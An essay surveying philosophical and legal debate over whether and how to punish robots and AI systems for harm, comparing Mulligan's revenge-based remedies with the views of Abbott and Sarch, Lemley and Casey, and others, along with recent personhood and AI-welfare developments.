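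Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace many such disputes to an older disagreement among philosophers about whether an agent's responsibility depends on its capacities or on our practices of holding agents responsible. If it depends on our practices, experiments in which people blame machines could be evidence about the machines' guilt as well as human psychology. But Oimann and Tollon point out that the blame must also be fitting, since young children would not become responsible just because most people started blaming them.

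Mulligan's conclusion mostly holds even with these extra options, because none of them gives an unconscious machine an interest in being spared. Altehenger and colleagues offer a modest reason not to blame such a machine. They think blaming something that isn't blameworthy is unfitting, like being amused by a joke that isn't funny, although the blame may still be justified overall.

But the fact that a robot is "not undeserving" of punishment is not a reason to punish it, just as a rock's lack of any claim to protection is not a reason to smash it. Mulligan recognises this and gives satisfaction as the reason. Satisfaction in her sense requires a wrongdoer, though, and a rock is not one. Mulligan answers the objection about guilt by comparing the robot to a rock, but the comparison makes it harder to see how punishing the robot could satisfy anyone.

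Goetze compares punishing a machine to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather. Goetze thinks releasing emotion is a less important function of blame than telling wrongdoers they behaved badly and pushing them to do better. Without a responsible subject, blame is "merely shouting into the void", even if it brings some catharsis. Mulligan could reply that the victim's feelings are her main concern, and that other people would hear the blame. Altehenger and colleagues support her by arguing that blaming an AI system can still register a protest, show commitment to a norm and start a conversation with third parties.

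### Feelings as reasons

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues in reply to Danaher that the strength of people's anger is not itself a sign that robots should be punished. He draws on the philosopher Isaac Wiegman's account of anger. Anger makes people want to punish wrongdoers whether or not punishment does any good, but Wiegman thinks it evolved because punishment had useful effects, such as deterrence. If so, the feeling that punishment is right regardless of its effects is poor evidence that it is. Kraaijeveld concludes that people should learn to control these feelings when a robot does harm and nobody is to blame, much as they can learn to control implicit biases.

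This does little to weaken Mulligan's main argument, since she would punish robots to benefit victims, not because anger shows that robots deserve it. Kraaijeveld's advice about self-control is a bigger challenge. Mulligan considers whether people should train themselves out of mistaken emotions about robots, but she does not count anger at the gardening robot among them. Yet resentment usually involves thinking that someone has wronged you, and her third step shows at most that the robot harmed you. Still, an injured person may find it much harder to let go of anger than Kraaijeveld's comparison with bias implies.

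Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, makes the strongest case for punishment, but for a different kind of machine, a future military robot that learns from moral criticism. It would have "machine guilt", an internal state that represents a wrong and its seriousness and changes how the robot acts in future. Cogley argues that such a robot could deserve blame even if it felt no pain, because it could acknowledge its fault and correct it. Since punishment in the strict sense may require harm, he uses "punishment*" to mean disabling or destroying a robot in a way that condemns what it did. He thinks this could deter others, restore trust and teach the robot and those around it.

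Nothing in Mulligan's description suggests that the gardening robot has machine guilt. Goetze would also object that retraining a system with penalties is more like retraining a dangerous dog than blaming a person. If a victim smashes a robot with a baseball bat, that robot cannot learn from the experience, although other robots might.

Cogley is much less sympathetic to revenge than Mulligan. He thinks that if people want to punish because they enjoy hurting a wrongdoer, and punishing a robot cannot give them that enjoyment, they have reason to question the desire, even when the wrongdoer is human. Mulligan's argument does not require the robot to suffer, but it does depend on the view that the law should try to satisfy the victim's wish for revenge.

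## How the law could punish a machine, and the case against it

Mulligan suggests four remedies for harm done by robots, most of them adapted from old law. From about the ninth century to the nineteenth, European courts tried animals for killing people, and English law confiscated objects that had caused a death. Her remedies differ a good deal in what they give the victim and what they take from the robot's owner, who may have done nothing wrong.

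### One injury, four remedies

To compare the remedies, suppose that a bakery's delivery robot, worth $20,000, swerves on the pavement and breaks a neighbour's wrist. Nobody can explain the swerve, and the baker had maintained the robot properly. The manufacturer's insurer pays the neighbour's medical bills and lost wages, which total $5,000.

Under noxal surrender, the court hands the robot to the neighbour, who can use or destroy it. The baker loses $20,000. If the neighbour sells the robot, they receive five times the cost of the injury, which looks more like a windfall than revenge. Smashing it instead means giving up that $20,000, which at least shows how much the revenge was worth to them.

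Under forfeiture, the authorities take the robot and destroy it. The baker again loses $20,000, and the neighbour gets the $5,000 and the knowledge that the robot is gone. Mulligan compares this to the destruction of dangerous dogs, but the California statute she cites applies when releasing the dog would pose a significant threat to the public, so it concerns future danger rather than the victim's feelings. If a technician fixed the robot, the comparison would no longer support destroying it.

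The deodand was an object that had caused a person's death and was therefore forfeit to the English Crown. In practice, the jury usually set a value on the object, and the owner paid that sum and kept it. Under this rule, the baker would pay $20,000 and keep using the robot to deliver bread. The neighbour might receive only the verdict, because the money historically went to the Crown and Mulligan doesn't say who should receive it now. She expects payment to satisfy victims less than forfeiture would. The payment also depends on the object's value rather than the harm, so a cheap robot that broke someone's neck would cost its owner less than an expensive one that broke a wrist.

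The mildest remedy is to have someone inspect the robot's code, check whether the harm was avoidable, and then add to the program or erase the robot's memory so it has to relearn. Suppose this costs $2,000 and takes two weeks. The neighbour may get an explanation and some assurance that the robot won't do it again. Mulligan leaves open whether the baker has to pay. If so, the baker loses $2,000, two weeks' use of the robot and whatever it had learned about the route.

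Mulligan suggests this milder treatment when a robot is unique, hard to replace or unusually expensive relative to the harm. A $20,000 robot that did $5,000 of damage arguably qualifies. Many useful robots will cost more than the minor injuries they cause, so her exception might rule out smashing the robot with a baseball bat in most cases.

Mulligan takes the owner's loss seriously. In civil asset forfeiture, US authorities seize property used in a crime, sometimes from owners who had no part in it, and she agrees with critics that this does tremendous harm for little evident benefit. She thinks robots are different because an autonomous robot is an agent, while a car with a human driver is only a tool. That difference may explain why the neighbour is angry at the robot, but the baker still loses $20,000.

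Mulligan's practical replies are better. The threat of forfeiture would encourage owners to train and supervise their robots, although she admits that they cannot know exactly what will work. Owners could also buy insurance, which would protect the baker but might spoil the revenge if the neighbour saw an identical robot the next morning.

### Software with many copies

In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), Lemley and Casey argue that if 10,000 robots run the same program, it makes no sense to shut down only the one that caused harm. But if the robots were useless without the program, destroying every copy in response to a broken wrist would cost their owners $200 million, and nearly all of those owners would have had no part in the case. Lemley and Casey think it would go too far to disable their machines with a so-called software upgrade.

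Mulligan's gardening robot partly avoids this problem because it went wrong alone, after experiences the other robots did not have. Destroying it would remove something that exists nowhere else. But robots in a fleet increasingly share what they learn, as Lemley and Casey say Tesla's cars do. If every robot learns from one robot's experience, there may soon be no single culprit.

For a program without a body, noxal surrender would mean giving the victim a copy while the company kept its own, and it is hard to see what power the victim would regain. Forfeiture would fail if a backup survived. A jury setting a deodand would have to choose between the value of one copy, which costs almost nothing to make, and the value of the whole program, which might be enormous.

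Retraining is the only remedy that copying makes easier, since a company can send a correction to every machine it has sold. But a judge cannot simply order a car not to hit children. Lemley and Casey point out that a court order has to be specific, such as one requiring the car to stop if the chance of a pedestrian entering the intersection exceeds 0.2 percent. They would also give companies time to test the new code, because a hasty correction could do more harm than the original fault.

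### Is revenge on a robot a waste?

Lemley and Casey describe Mulligan as "half-jokingly" proposing a right to punch robots. This undersells her argument, though they add that the proposal has a serious idea behind it. They think much of the law's search for someone to blame serves to make victims feel better, and that in such cases the punishment is itself a kind of compensation. They accept that punishing a robot may benefit the victim, but they call it socially wasteful and compare it to kicking a puppy that cannot understand why someone is hurting it. They would rather direct the impulse to punish elsewhere, and in some cases would keep juries from deciding the remedy.

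The puppy is a poor comparison, since kicking a puppy is wrong mainly because it hurts the puppy. The point about waste is stronger. Smashing the bakery's robot destroys $20,000 of useful machinery, while an apology or a public finding of fault might cost very little. Mulligan would punish robots only if people benefit in the right way, so she has reason to weigh the victim's satisfaction against the value of the robot, but she never does.

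Lemley and Casey do support what they call the "robot death penalty", in which a court could order an owner to shut down a robot that is causing unjustified harm and that nobody can correct. They think this should be rare, since a learning machine's good and bad behaviour may have the same source, and destroying the machine also destroys whatever was new and useful about it. The neighbour might well enjoy seeing the bakery's robot shut down, but that satisfaction would be a side effect of a decision about safety.

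### Could a machine be a criminal?

Mulligan starts from tort law and asks what a victim still lacks after receiving money. Much of the later debate is instead about whether a court could convict a machine of a crime. Gabriel Hallevy, the best-known defender of the idea, argues in a 2010 article quoted in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* that if an AI system meets every element of an offence, there is no reason not to hold it criminally liable. The law already convicts corporations, which are not human either, and he sees no substantive legal difference between them and AI systems.

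Ying Hu (2019) also relies on the comparison with corporations but would punish fewer machines. To be punishable, a robot would need to have algorithms that make nontrivial moral decisions, be able to communicate those decisions to humans, and be permitted to act without immediate human supervision. The gardening robot acts unsupervised, but nothing suggests that it makes moral decisions.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch examine the case for punishment more sympathetically than most opponents do. They begin with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program spent $100 in bitcoin each week at an online market. After the program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, Swiss police seized it and its purchases. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

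The artists had knowingly sent the program to shop in a place where people sell drugs. Abbott and Sarch are more interested in what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a person, but no identifiable human is criminally culpable. They imagine a program that buys class materials for new Harvard students. It reads online discussions of engineering projects, unexpectedly learns to order radioactive material, and ships it to student housing, killing students.

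Criminal law has several ways to hold the people behind a harmful act responsible, but none applies to the Harvard programmers, who intended nothing illegal and took reasonable care. It can convict an adult who uses a young child to deliver drugs, because that adult knows what the child will do. It can convict people for carelessness, but only if the danger was foreseeable. It can convict a burglar of murder if a startled homeowner dies of a heart attack, because the burglar had already committed a crime.

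Abbott and Sarch count as Hard AI Crimes cases where thousands of people contributed to a program and a court could not realistically sort out their roles, and cases where each person's mistake was too trivial to prosecute. They expect nearly all AI crimes to be traceable to people, and in 2019 they knew of no high-profile examples of the hard kind.

### Three tests for punishing AI

Abbott and Sarch ask three questions about any punishment. Does it have enough benefits? Does it respect limits such as the rule against punishing people more than they deserve? Is it better than the alternatives, including doing nothing?

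They find two main benefits. Punishing an AI system would probably not deter other AI systems, but it could deter developers, owners and users who would lose money if a court destroyed a system. It could also have an expressive benefit, by condemning the harm and affirming the victim's rights and value. Here they cite Mulligan for the idea that punishing robots can satisfy victims, but they have in mind official condemnation through a criminal conviction. Mulligan also wants official recognition, as part of a remedy that gives the victim power over the robot.

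Abbott and Sarch have three worries about this benefit. The first is that punishing AI to please people who want retaliation resembles giving in to mob justice. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who observed that if it is unjust for people to demand blood, it is also unjust for the law to satisfy them, even if doing so is prudent. They also worry that the habit of punishing machines could carry over into how people treat each other. Finally, convicting an AI could suggest that it is an actor on a par with a human being, which might strengthen the view that it has rights.

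The worry about mob justice applies to Mulligan's argument mainly because of the baker. If a robot has no interests, a crowd demanding its destruction does it no injustice, but it may still be unjust to take $20,000 from a blameless owner because the neighbour is angry. As for equality with humans, handing over a robot need not suggest that it resembles a person, since noxal surrender also applied to objects. But Mulligan wants the authorities to recognise publicly that the robot did wrong, and this could encourage people to see it as a wrongdoer like any other.

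On the limits, Abbott and Sarch are surprisingly permissive. The obvious objection is that a machine has no guilty mind. They consider three ways around it:

- A court could attribute a human's state of mind to the machine, as it does with corporations. This helps little with Hard AI Crimes, where there may be no guilty human to borrow from.
- Legislators could create strict liability offences, which need no guilty mind. Such offences are unfair to people, but a machine without interests has no claim to that protection. Legislators would also have to deal with the rule that every crime requires a voluntary act.
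- Courts could define a machine's intention by how it behaves. If a car watches for ways to make hitting a pedestrian more likely and adjusts its driving accordingly, a court could say that it intends to hit the pedestrian.

The last approach would require expert evidence about how the system works, and Abbott and Sarch admit that much of the theory is missing. They also cite Mulligan's concern that punishment could harm innocent owners of unique or expensive robots. They reply that all punishment can hurt innocent people, such as a prisoner's children, and that courts could reduce the harm by reprogramming a machine instead of destroying it. Their reply shows that the baker's loss is not an objection specific to punishing machines, but it does not make the loss fair.

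Punishing AI seems coherent to Abbott and Sarch, but they think the alternatives are better. Punishing AI would require major changes to criminal law to deal with a problem that may be rare. It could also confuse the public about what AI is and lead to "rights creep", in which machines gradually acquire rights after becoming legal persons, much as corporations have.

They prefer new crimes for people who negligently design, test or operate AI systems. They also propose that each system have a Responsible Person with a legal duty to supervise it. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, then the developer if there is no owner, then the user. A court could convict the Responsible Person for neglecting that duty. Victims could also sue them, or claim from a fund financed by a tax on AI, like the US programme for people injured by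 vaccines.

Abbott and Sarch think that convicting the Responsible Person would bring much of the expressive benefit of convicting the AI. If so, Mulligan's remedy would lose much of its appeal. But under their preferred scheme, nobody could be convicted in the cases that concern her, such as when the Responsible Person did everything the law required and the robot still broke the neighbour's wrist. Abbott and Sarch consider strict criminal liability for such cases but have serious reservations about it. The neighbour would still receive compensation through civil liability or the fund, and would then be in the same position as Mulligan's frustrated pedestrian.

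Their objections about guilty minds and voluntary acts hardly affect Mulligan, because she does not need a court to convict the robot.

### Legal persons and liability shields

Abbott and Sarch think a court could not convict an AI system unless the law treated it as a legal person, meaning something that can have legal rights or duties. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, and more than 150 experts signed a letter of protest.

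Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argue in *Of, For, and By the People* that the difficulty of holding "electronic persons" accountable outweighs the uncertain moral interests that personhood might protect. They warn that people and companies could avoid liability by having a machine held liable in their place. The machine would have no money to pay its victims unless someone funded it.

Mulligan largely avoids this objection too, because she would let the law make companies pay regardless of what happens to the robot. However, a company might still welcome a ceremony that blames its product.

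No legislature appears to have made AI criminally liable as of December 2026, and several US states have passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes such laws in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024), which also bar legal personhood for animals and the environment. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) also counts a 2023 North Dakota law, but Liebman explains that legislators removed the ban from that bill before passing it.

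Tennessee may have joined them. AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed a bill excluding AI from legal personhood, but The Regulatory Review still listed the state's bill as pending in late June. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March.

One motive for such bills is the fear that people will use AI to avoid liability. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that lawmakers and legal experts worry about companies using AI personhood to evade responsibility. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator is introducing a bill that would also prevent anyone from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

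These laws are an obstacle for Hallevy and Hu, but probably not for Mulligan. A court can take a robot from its owner as property without treating it as a person, just as the authorities can destroy a dangerous dog without making it a legal person.

### Cruelty to robots

The objection about cruelty applies most directly to noxal surrender, because the victim may carry out the violence in person. According to Mulligan, Kate Darling thinks governments should protect robots from cruelty, even though robots do not suffer, because of how cruelty changes the person who commits it. Her argument resembles Kant's view that a man who has his old dog shot when it can no longer work damages his own humanity. A parent whom Mulligan cites has a similar but milder worry, that a child who bosses a voice assistant around may not see why people deserve better.

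Mulligan accepts Darling's principle that people should treat robots in whatever way is good for people. Torturing an innocent robot may harm the torturer, but she thinks formal revenge on a robot that has done harm may not. She thinks it may even restore the victim's confidence and sense of autonomy. She adds that a robot "will experience neither pain nor shame", so there is no reason to spare it for its own sake.

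This is a fair reply, but the more a robot seems like a person, the more satisfying the revenge may be, and the more beating it may resemble beating a person. Abbott and Sarch fear that treating AI as accountable could make it seem more like a person and lead to more vandalism and attacks. Mulligan relies on the formal setting to contain the violence, yet her victim beats the robot alone in an empty field. Having an official destroy the robot would reduce the risk, but the victim would lose the control that Mulligan thinks is so satisfying.

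Mulligan's premise that robots feel nothing is also less secure than it was in 2018. *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that in October the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty toward its models. The ban took effect in November and covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration or research. Anthropic does not claim that its models suffer, and The Regulatory Review quotes it as calling its model's moral status "deeply uncertain".

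Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agrees with Mulligan's premise, arguing that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot, in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026), reports his view that models will become very hard to control if they are trained to believe that their welfare matters. Even if he is right about control, that does not settle whether they can suffer. A bill like the Missouri House's *HB 1769*, which would declare all AI systems non-sentient under state law, would not settle it either.

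Mulligan excluded conscious robots from her argument and presumed that the question of consciousness would not arise for near-future robots. If some machines might be conscious, courts would need to decide which ones her argument still covers. Abbott and Sarch likewise say that their reasoning about strict liability would change if AI could feel pleasure or pain. The issue may never arise for a simple delivery robot, but it is more likely to arise for a machine that people find satisfying to punish because it seems to understand what it did.
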